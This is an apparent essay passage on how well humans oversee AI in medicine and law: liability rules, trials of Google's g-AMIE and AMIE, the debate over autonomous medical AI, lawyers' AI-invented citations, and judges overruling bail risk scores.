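The law could make the developer, rather than the reviewer, pay compensation. This makes sense when the fault lies in the software, because the developer can correct it for every hospital at once. But a developer can't easily stop a hospital from giving reviewers too little time, or from using a tool on children when it was tested only on adults.

The hospital decides how many radiologists review its scans, so there is a good case for making it pay for harm that results from that decision. If a radiologist costs $1,000 a day, having ten review the day's 500 scans costs $9,000 more than having one do it. If the closer review prevents an average of $12,000 a day in harm to patients, the hospital should hire all ten, and it has a financial reason to do so if it must pay for that harm. If the radiologist must pay instead, the hospital saves money by hiring only one, at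 least until radiologists refuse the job or demand much higher pay.

Under negligence law, an injured patient generally has to show that someone was careless. Strict liability removes this requirement, so the developer or hospital pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. This helps patients when nobody can tell whether the software or the reviewer was at fault.

Strict liability can also discourage hospitals from using a safer system if it applies only to AI. Suppose physicians working alone harm 40 patients in 10,000, 10 of them through carelessness, and an AI system would harm 20. If the hospital pays for every AI error but only for careless human ones, it compensates 20 patients when it uses the AI and 10 when it doesn't. It then has a financial reason to choose the option that harms twice as many patients. Applying the same rule to both would remove this problem.

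Another option is to divide the cost. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which exposure had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a court can estimate how long someone worked with asbestos much more easily than how much a reviewer's answers contributed to an AI system's mistake. Proportional liability can also leave victims without full compensation if one of the companies has gone bankrupt. Later in 2006, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that victims could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer.

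Insurance can make sure that compensation is available, whoever is liable. It could also encourage better review if insurers charged hospitals more when their reviewers had only 58 seconds per scan. But if premiums don't depend on how a hospital works, insurance weakens the hospital's reason to take care. Patients may still need a right to make the hospital investigate and report what went wrong.

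### More careful or more defensive

The law could also hold reviewers personally liable. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that feeling accountable could make overseers more attentive, but could also cause stress and discourage them from overruling the system. A reviewer who has to file a report each time she overrules the AI, and fears she couldn't justify doing so, may accept an answer she thinks is wrong.

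A reviewer who wants to protect herself will consider which mistake would get her into more trouble. If she expects five times as much trouble for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly accepting its answer, she is safer accepting it unless she is at least 83% sure that it is wrong. If both mistakes harm patients equally, she should overrule the AI whenever she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. If missing an AI error would get her into five times as much trouble as wrongly overruling it, she is safer overruling it even when she is only 17% sure that it is wrong, so she will reject many correct answers.

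Liability could still improve her decisions if it made her examine each scan more closely. She could compare a scan with an earlier one or call a colleague if she had 9.6 minutes for it, but in 58 seconds she can do very little more. The threat of blame would then mostly change how readily she overrules the AI.

Hospitals can reduce the pressure on reviewers to be defensive by judging them on how they examined a case instead of on whether they agreed with the AI. They could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including ones where the reviewer accepted the AI's answer, so that reviewers can't count on avoiding paperwork by agreeing.

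## Physicians overseeing AI diagnosis and treatment

Physicians often take responsibility for consultations that a nurse practitioner conducted. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with g-AMIE, a Google AI system that interviews patients by text but must leave all medical advice to a physician.

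g-AMIE starts with the patient's symptoms, medical history and medicines. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks further questions to decide between them. It then summarises the conversation and invites the patient to correct the summary. A separate program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. If the patient asks whether it could be cancer, for example, g-AMIE replies that it can't discuss specific possibilities yet.

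After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician has acted, which can be hours after the interview.

The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to interview without giving advice, then write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and another group of physicians rated the results.

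| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

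An automated rater scored the top diagnoses, and physicians judged whether the edits improved them.

### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20.

The reviewers improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often than g-AMIE's, probably because the clinicians' had more errors to fix. Vedadi and colleagues point to another possible cause, regression toward the mean. A draft with an unusually high rating tends to get a lower one the next time, even if nobody has made it worse, and g-AMIE's drafts started with the highest ratings.

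Some of the edits may have protected patients without improving the diagnosis. Reviewers often added an important test or moved the patient to a higher level of care. They also removed details that g-AMIE had invented or got wrong. Such mistakes were about as common in g-AMIE's notes (12.5%) as in those of the two groups of clinicians (14.3% and 21%). A few could have mattered. For example, one note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the lack of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder.

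Many other edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. Edits tended to improve follow-up plans but worsen the choice of tests.

Sending one patient to hospital in time could easily outweigh several slightly worse lists of diagnoses. But the study didn't measure harm, and the independent physicians thought reviewers had edited g-AMIE's message to the patient inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

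Reviewers read the same conversation that g-AMIE had conducted, so they had no facts about the patient that it lacked and could contribute little except better reasoning. They could ask for a follow-up consultation, but several later said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. They might have corrected more diagnoses if they could have asked the patient one more question.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. That saving is useful, but the remaining 60% is still a lot of time to spend on edits that rarely improve the diagnosis.

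The patient actors preferred g-AMIE to both groups of clinicians on every measure, including empathy, listening and putting them at ease. Its replies were much longer than the clinicians' and repeatedly expressed understanding.

Vedadi and colleagues concede that their study probably underestimates clinicians' performance. The clinicians had no training in interviewing patients by text without giving advice, and medical schools often teach physicians to link their questions to a diagnosis. The patients were actors with invented problems. These are good reasons to doubt that g-AMIE would outperform clinicians by as much in a real clinic.

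They matter less when comparing g-AMIE's own drafts before and after editing. The main problem with that comparison is that the reviewers had no training in the task either. They may also have edited for purposes the raters didn't consider, such as billing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### Cardiologists who could question the AI

In another trial, physicians made the assessments themselves, with AMIE's help. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. The cardiologists could see the raw scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only the written reports. Specialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which one had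 been made with AMIE.

The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. They found important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

The cardiologists also corrected AMIE. In one case, it reported abnormal muscle ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber, though the scan report mentioned none. It withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it concluded that one of two tests must be wrong because they gave different values for how well the heart was pumping. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and saw that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests. AMIE didn't have the test dates, so the hospital could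 prevent this mistake by supplying them.

Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations by AMIE in 6.5% of cases, but that figure excludes any they missed. The trial also can't show whether the cardiologists improved on AMIE, because the specialists compared cardiologists who had AMIE with cardiologists who didn't, not with AMIE alone. It is good evidence of augmentation but not of synergy, and it measured the quality of written assessments, not patient outcomes.

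### Physicians who score below the model

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who used it, which made it hard to ignore the possibility that physicians hold AI back. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial matters mainly for the experiments that followed it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), but changed how physicians worked with GPT-4. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI assessed the case first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly better than either arrangement.

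This is evidence that the poor result in 2024 came partly from how physicians used the model, not just from having a physician involved. The AI alone still had the highest average, so this isn't evidence of synergy. The study had only 70 physicians, so it could have missed a modest difference.

When physicians gave their opinion first, the AI's opinion, which was supposed to be independent, tended to follow theirs. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician who treats this agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI answer before it sees the physician's view and showing her its answer only after she has recorded her own.

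A trial with a newer model found a larger gap. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, read difficult written cases and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Their lists included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5's own lists included it 77.1% of the time.

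In 178 responses, the physician started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 suggested the right one. Physicians switched to the right answer in 85 of these and kept a wrong one in 93. Only one right answer became wrong after a bad suggestion. The physicians therefore lost accuracy by ignoring good advice.

### The argument for autonomous AI

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay arguing that physicians' supervision may soon make care worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors consider autonomous AI, which acts without a physician's approval. Their argument runs as follows:

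1. AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
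4. AI alone is therefore likely to give better care at these tasks than physicians, with or without AI.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some, "maybe many," medical workflows by 2030. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

Most of the evidence for AI's current lead comes from simulated or written cases. epocrates reports that the AI system AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Some comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes one in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed about four times as many difficult cases as physicians who had no access to colleagues,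 textbooks or the internet.

Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the first notes on 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model's diagnosis was right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. However, Bentegeac and colleagues cite a large review in which language models outperformed clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

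Many of those losses could be due to old models. Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable if the question is what current models can do. But they also rely on results from models that companies have since replaced, so new comparisons using current models would be the fairest test of their claim.

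The claim that physicians worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them has stronger support. It fits both the pooled experiments on humans and AI and the nephrology trial. Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) reports that Emanuel explains the claim with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A physician who fixed half of that AI's errors would improve on it only if they changed fewer than about one in 2,000 of its right answers to wrong ones.

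No diagnostic system in these studies comes near 99.9%. GPT-5 was right in 77.1% of the kidney cases, so a physician who fixed half of its errors could have changed one in seven of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved on its accuracy. The physicians were right in only 57.5%, so they must have rejected at least a quarter of GPT-5's right answers. The conclusion can hold even when AI is far from perfect, if physicians are poor at recognising when it is right.

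But the conclusion doesn't apply to every way of involving a physician. She might still improve the result by reviewing only doubtful cases, or by examining the patient and reporting her findings to the AI.

In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and his co-authors accept that AI may help physicians deliver good care, but reject medical societies' position that doctors must always have the final say.

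### The replies

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that physicians still match or outperform AI in a few recent studies, and that AI can behave unpredictably when testers try to make it fail. They also note that the law, insurers and regulators mostly assume a human supervises, which makes it hard to test AI alone on real patients.

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, but it doesn't affect the results of the trials they cite. Curai itself still employs physicians to handle prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

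The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasize a similar role. With the Digital Medicine Society, it has published a framework that keeps physicians central to patient care. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the framework covers five lasting responsibilities rather than every task physicians do now. These include maintaining patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment and making sure that medical AI is safe.

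John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That is true, but it doesn't answer the essay's claim that AI will be better at particular tasks. If AI diagnoses more accurately, a physician's other skills are a reason to keep her in the clinic, but they don't justify letting her overrule the diagnosis. Whyte also objects that much of the evidence comes from simulations and that real patients often fail to communicate well with language models. This objection is more serious, because a model can't diagnose from symptoms that nobody has described to it.

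Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, gives a different reason for caution. Hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care, often without better results for patients. In a recent randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial shows that better scores on the five tasks may not mean healthier patients, though it can't show how AI alone would do, because clinicians were still in charge.

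Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that the human sometimes makes the combined result worse. He compares physicians to doormen, whom people expected to disappear when buildings got automatic doors. Some kept their jobs because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. The comparison supports keeping physicians for communication, but the doormen who remain mostly work in expensive buildings. Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class".

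### Where physicians already review less

Some services have reduced physicians' review without removing it. Vedadi and colleagues report that a general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan, within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends only the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This takes far less of their time, but nobody catches a wrong answer that the chatbot gives confidently.

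In breast screening, Vedadi and colleagues cite research in which AI significantly reduced the workload with no loss in cancer detection. AI can reduce the workload even if a radiologist still reads every mammogram. Suppose two radiologists normally read each of 10,000 mammograms. If a clinic keeps the second reader only for the 1,000 that the AI rates most suspicious, the radiologists do 11,000 readings instead of 20,000. A full comparison would also count false alarms and the cancers that appear between screenings.

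AI has more autonomy in insulin dosing, where it adjusts treatment without a physician approving each change. Medical Economics reports that in a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose physicians adjusted the dose took more than 56 days. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes UpDoc, a system for insulin instructions that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

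Insulin dosing suits this arrangement unusually well because patients measure their blood sugar often, so a poor dose is noticed quickly, and the clinician's limits restrict the harm one mistake can do. Standard care may also be slow simply because patients wait for someone to review their readings. The trial therefore gives little support for removing physicians from decisions with delayed or hidden results, such as whether a lump is cancer.

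Utah's prescription renewals fall somewhere in between. A physician has already chosen the drug, but the record may not show a side effect. Doctronic's reported agreement with physicians doesn't measure how patients fared. Useful measures would include how many patients had a harmful reaction that a physician would have prevented, and how many avoided running out of medicine. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* notes that Doctronic also offers an "AI doctor" that suggests diagnoses. Good results for renewals wouldn't show that the AI doctor is safe, because nobody has yet diagnosed the patients who use it.

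The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025).

### Four decisions about one patient

Suppose a 70-year-old trumpet player has a cough, and a scan shows a spot on his lung. Someone has to read the scan, work out what the spot is, choose a treatment and obtain his consent. A physician may contribute something different to each of these steps.

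| Decision | Physician's main contribution | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scan | Correctness | A specialised tool that makes fewer errors on similar patients |
| Diagnosing the spot | Context, and some correctness | A system that receives the same history and examination findings |
| Choosing a treatment | Context about what he wants | A system that asks him and compares the options |
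| Obtaining consent | Communication and responsibility | AI for much of the explaining, but not for answering for the plan |

A radiologist usually sees the same image as the AI, so what she adds depends largely on how often the AI is wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a test in which five general-purpose models read a single head scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed, which is treated very differently, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. Specialised tools can also fail on unfamiliar patients. Some that detect wrist fractures raise many false alarms in children, whose bones are still growing.

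To diagnose the spot, someone needs to know whether he has lost weight, what he has breathed in at work, and whether an old scan from another hospital shows the same spot. An AI system could ask about all of these, and g-AMIE covered more warning signs than the clinicians did. But it can't feel for a swollen lymph node in his neck. The clinicians' notes were consistently better than g-AMIE's in the section for measurements and examination findings. A physician who examines him and gives the AI her findings may therefore add more than a physician who only edits its diagnosis.

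Suppose a patient has early lung cancer, and radiation would spare more of his lung than an operation but leave the cancer somewhat more likely to return. A guideline might favour the operation for most patients his age, but he may care more about keeping enough breath to play the trumpet than about reducing that risk. His physician contributes to the decision if she finds this out and can change the plan.

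The overseeing physician may also improve the management plan. g-AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the recommended next steps on average, which left plenty to correct.

Physicians may be more useful as editors of explanations for consent than they were as editors of g-AMIE's diagnoses. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI draft, compared with 64.6% when a physician wrote alone and 53.3% when AI wrote alone. Patients and their families did not rate the explanations.

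Some patients want a doctor's presence as well as a clear explanation. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted AI to remain a tool and a doctor to explain things to him in person. But Lantos, a physician who was treated for a serious illness, found chatbots better than his doctors at helping him understand what was happening. He expects AI to counsel patients while physicians insert stents.

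The trumpet player could get his explanation from either the AI or a physician. But if he chooses radiation against the AI's advice, he also needs someone who has the authority to arrange it and will take responsibility if it goes wrong.

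## Lawyers and judges who use AI

A lawyer argues for one side, while a judge decides between the sides and gives reasons. If a lawyer signs an AI-drafted brief, an opponent will look for mistakes in it and the judge doesn't have to accept it. A judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling has no such opponent, and the parties must obey the ruling unless a higher court overturns it.

### Invented cases

The best-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. The plaintiff's lawyers in a personal injury suit against an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose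 name appeared on an invented opinion. Damien Charlotin describes the case in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with a barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's housing claim. In a second case heard alongside it, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

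Penalties in American courts have since grown. In October 2026, the court in the New York trademark case ordered the lawyer who had cited invented cases to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported him, according to The National Law Review. In September, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California attorney from an insurance case over three filings with false citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

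Another New York lawyer's brief still contained a chatbot's introduction, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) explains that he had let other people use his court login to file papers he had neither written nor read.

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The database grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older cases that Charlotin found only recently.

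The count includes people who represent themselves, so it doesn't measure carelessness among lawyers alone. It also can't show how often lawyers miss AI errors, because nobody records the briefs in which a lawyer noticed an invented case and deleted it.

### Errors that take longer to find

Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists. If a lookup takes a minute, the lawyer in the trademark case could have checked all 60 of his citations in an hour. His failure is therefore little evidence of how well lawyers review AI work when they try. A program could also check citations, so the need for this check is a weak reason to keep a lawyer.

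Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer. If each case takes 20 minutes to read, 60 cases take 20 hours. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose brief contained quotations that did not appear in the real decisions he cited. When told of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

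Specialised research tools reduce the risk of invented cases by retrieving real documents before they answer. But Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. They ran their tests in 2024, so newer tools may do better. Their definition of hallucination includes citing a real source for something it doesn't support, an error that a lawyer would miss by checking only that each case exists.

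A missed argument is harder still to find, because nothing in the draft is wrong. Suppose an AI drafts a sound defence to a contract claim but overlooks a clause that required the other side to sue within a year. The lawyer could verify every sentence and still lose a case she should have won. To notice the omission, she has to read the contract and think about the case herself, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

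Opposing lawyers have good reason to expose an invented case, and their client may recover its costs if they do, but they have no reason to mention a strong argument that the other side forgot. American lawyers must tell the court about binding authority against their client that the other side has missed, but they don't have to make the other side's argument. A lawyer's review is therefore most useful for finding omissions, because neither a citation checker nor an opponent will help with those.

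### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation.

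A lawyer's signature certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable effort, so she hasn't broken the rule if she reads every case but misses the best argument, though her client might sue her for negligence. The judge in the trademark case held that the lawyer would have violated the rule by citing cases he hadn't read, even if his whole explanation was true. On that reading, a lawyer can't meet her duty by having a program confirm that each case exists.

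The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' general professional duties to generative AI. To be competent, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and she must check its output. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure that staff are trained to follow them. A lawyer must tell a client about her use of AI if he asks, or if its output will influence an important decision in his case.

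This flexible standard suits tasks as different as summarising a letter and drafting an appeal, but it does little to help a lawyer decide how many of those 20 hours to spend. The firm in Brinsa's example had a policy and a training programme, but its lawyer still described decisions he had not opened.

### Loyalty and confidence

Some lawyers argue that they will remain necessary even if AI knows more law, because they owe duties to their clients. A lawyer must put her client's interests before her own, must keep his secrets, and normally can't represent his opponent. In many countries, legal privilege also stops a court from forcing her to reveal what he told her when seeking legal advice. A client who describes the same facts to a public chatbot may have no such protection.

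Jay Harrington, a former litigator who now runs a marketing agency for lawyers, writes on LexBlog that most AI tools come with contracts that disclaim warranties and limit damages to the fees paid, which leaves the risk with the lawyer who uses them. He expects clients to keep paying for someone who will take responsibility for the advice.

Confidentiality can make a lawyer a better reviewer of AI drafts because clients may tell her facts that the AI system doesn't have. Suppose an employer tells his lawyer in confidence that he knew about a worker's safety complaint when he fired her a day later. If an AI system that has seen only the personnel file drafts a brief stating that he didn't know about the complaint, the lawyer can delete that sentence.

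The argument is weaker as a prediction that lawyers will always be needed, because loyalty and confidentiality are legal duties that a legislature could extend to AI companies. A legislature could forbid these companies to use one client's information for another, make them liable for bad advice, and protect clients' conversations with their systems. Until that happens, clients have a good reason to confide in a lawyer. Opinion 512 addresses the same concern by telling lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's secrets into a tool that learns from what users type.

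A duty of loyalty also doesn't guarantee loyal conduct. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns more if a case drags on, while one who takes a share of the winnings may want to settle early. An AI system has no financial interests of its own, but the company that sells it does.

### When the other side has AI too

Another argument for keeping lawyers is that litigation is a contest. Both sides benefit when AI improves, so it can't give either a lasting lead. Whatever a good lawyer adds could therefore still decide the case, however capable the AI becomes.

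Suppose briefs are scored out of 100 for quality. Today's AI gives both sides a brief that scores 60, and one side's lawyer raises hers to 65. A few years later, AI gives both sides a brief that scores 90, and she raises hers to 95. Her client is ahead by five points each time. By contrast, a radiologist's corrections become less valuable as AI improves, because no opposing radiologist benefits from the same AI.

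But the argument depends on her still being able to add five points. If the AI's brief is worth 98, she can add only two. If her changes make it worse on balance, her client would do better to file it unedited, and an opponent who files an unedited AI brief will have the advantage. Chess is also competitive, and as both sides' computers improved, humans stopped adding anything to the best computers' play. Competition makes a human advantage more valuable, but it gives no reason to think the advantage will last.

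Human input could remain useful for longer in law than it did in chess, because a lawyer may know which arguments a particular judge dislikes, or notice that a witness is about to change his story. Those advantages come from context and from being in the room, so they give her little reason to rewrite the AI's legal analysis.

A lawyer's advantage can also be worth a lot to her client and little to anyone else. Suppose two companies dispute $500,000, and each has an even chance of winning if both rely on AI. Hiring a lawyer for $30,000 raises a company's chance to 60% if the other doesn't hire one, which is worth $50,000. If both hire equally good lawyers, each company's chance returns to 50%, and together they have spent $60,000. Each is still right to hire one, because its chance would otherwise fall to 40%. The public gains only if better arguments on both sides lead the court to better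 decisions.

### How well judges overrule risk scores

Judges are meant to be impartial, so researchers can ask more directly whether their involvement makes decisions more accurate. Most of the evidence concerns risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Many are simple formulas based on age, criminal record and current charges. Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed such scores in sentencing because judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

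*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested how judges in a large American city use this freedom. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They see a risk score and a recommendation, along with facts that the score ignores, such as the defendant's address and an officer's warnings.

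A judge might overrule the algorithm because she prefers to release more or fewer people. To measure her skill apart from this preference, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among the defendants she released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

Researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants whom a judge released. Suppose the algorithm would release 1,000 people. Judges released 800 of them, and 120 (15%) missed court or were arrested again. The other 200 were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. If 20 of them would have misbehaved, the true misconduct rate under the algorithm is 14%. If 80 would have, it is 20%. The share of judges in the study who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on what researchers assume about the defendants whom the algorithm would release but judges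 jailed.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because the city assigns cases to judges almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, a judge who releases 70% sees misconduct in 12% of those she releases, one who releases 80% sees 13%, and one who releases 90% sees 14%. Extending this trend suggests a misconduct rate of about 15% if everyone in the group were released. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of extending it.

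In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

Both groups of judges used the information in the score in much the same way and overruled it about equally often, but they differed in how they used facts the score left out. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to an officer's warning about aggravating circumstances, which predicts more. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra information therefore helped only the judges who could tell which facts mattered.

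A court could use these results to let its more accurate judges overrule the score freely and limit how often the others do, but it would first have to identify the more accurate judges. Years of experience and political affiliation don't help, because the two groups were similar in both. The more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that is a poor basis for restricting any particular judge.

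### A trial in which the score made no difference

In Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, for a random selection of cases and decided the others without it. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on her decisions.

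*Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on judges and AI, reports that the full results cover 1,891 cases. Decisions made with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time but were no more accurate than those made without it. A rough calculation from the trial's size suggests it could have missed an improvement of up to about four percentage points.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had decided alone. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made decisions less accurate.

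This result can be consistent with the finding that algorithms outperform most judges, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranks defendants, with the share released held constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score's recommendations, including how strict they were, and found that too many of them were for cash bail. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants would miss court or reoffend, and a score ranks all 100 perfectly by risk but recommends bail for the top 50. Its recommendations would be needlessly harsh to 20 people, but a judge who used its ranking and required bail only for the top 30 would make no mistakes. The studies also covered different courts and scores, and the Wisconsin judge may have been better than most.

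A recommendation can affect a judge's decision even if she learns nothing about the defendant from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for her decision. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, for example, she can point out that the algorithm recommended it.

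A sentencing judge must consider what the offender deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, so a sentence that departs from a risk score isn't necessarily a mistake. This evidence therefore doesn't show that judges are worse than algorithms at sentencing. But some departures are hard to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from Virginia in which judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

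### Whether the judge must have reasoned to the result

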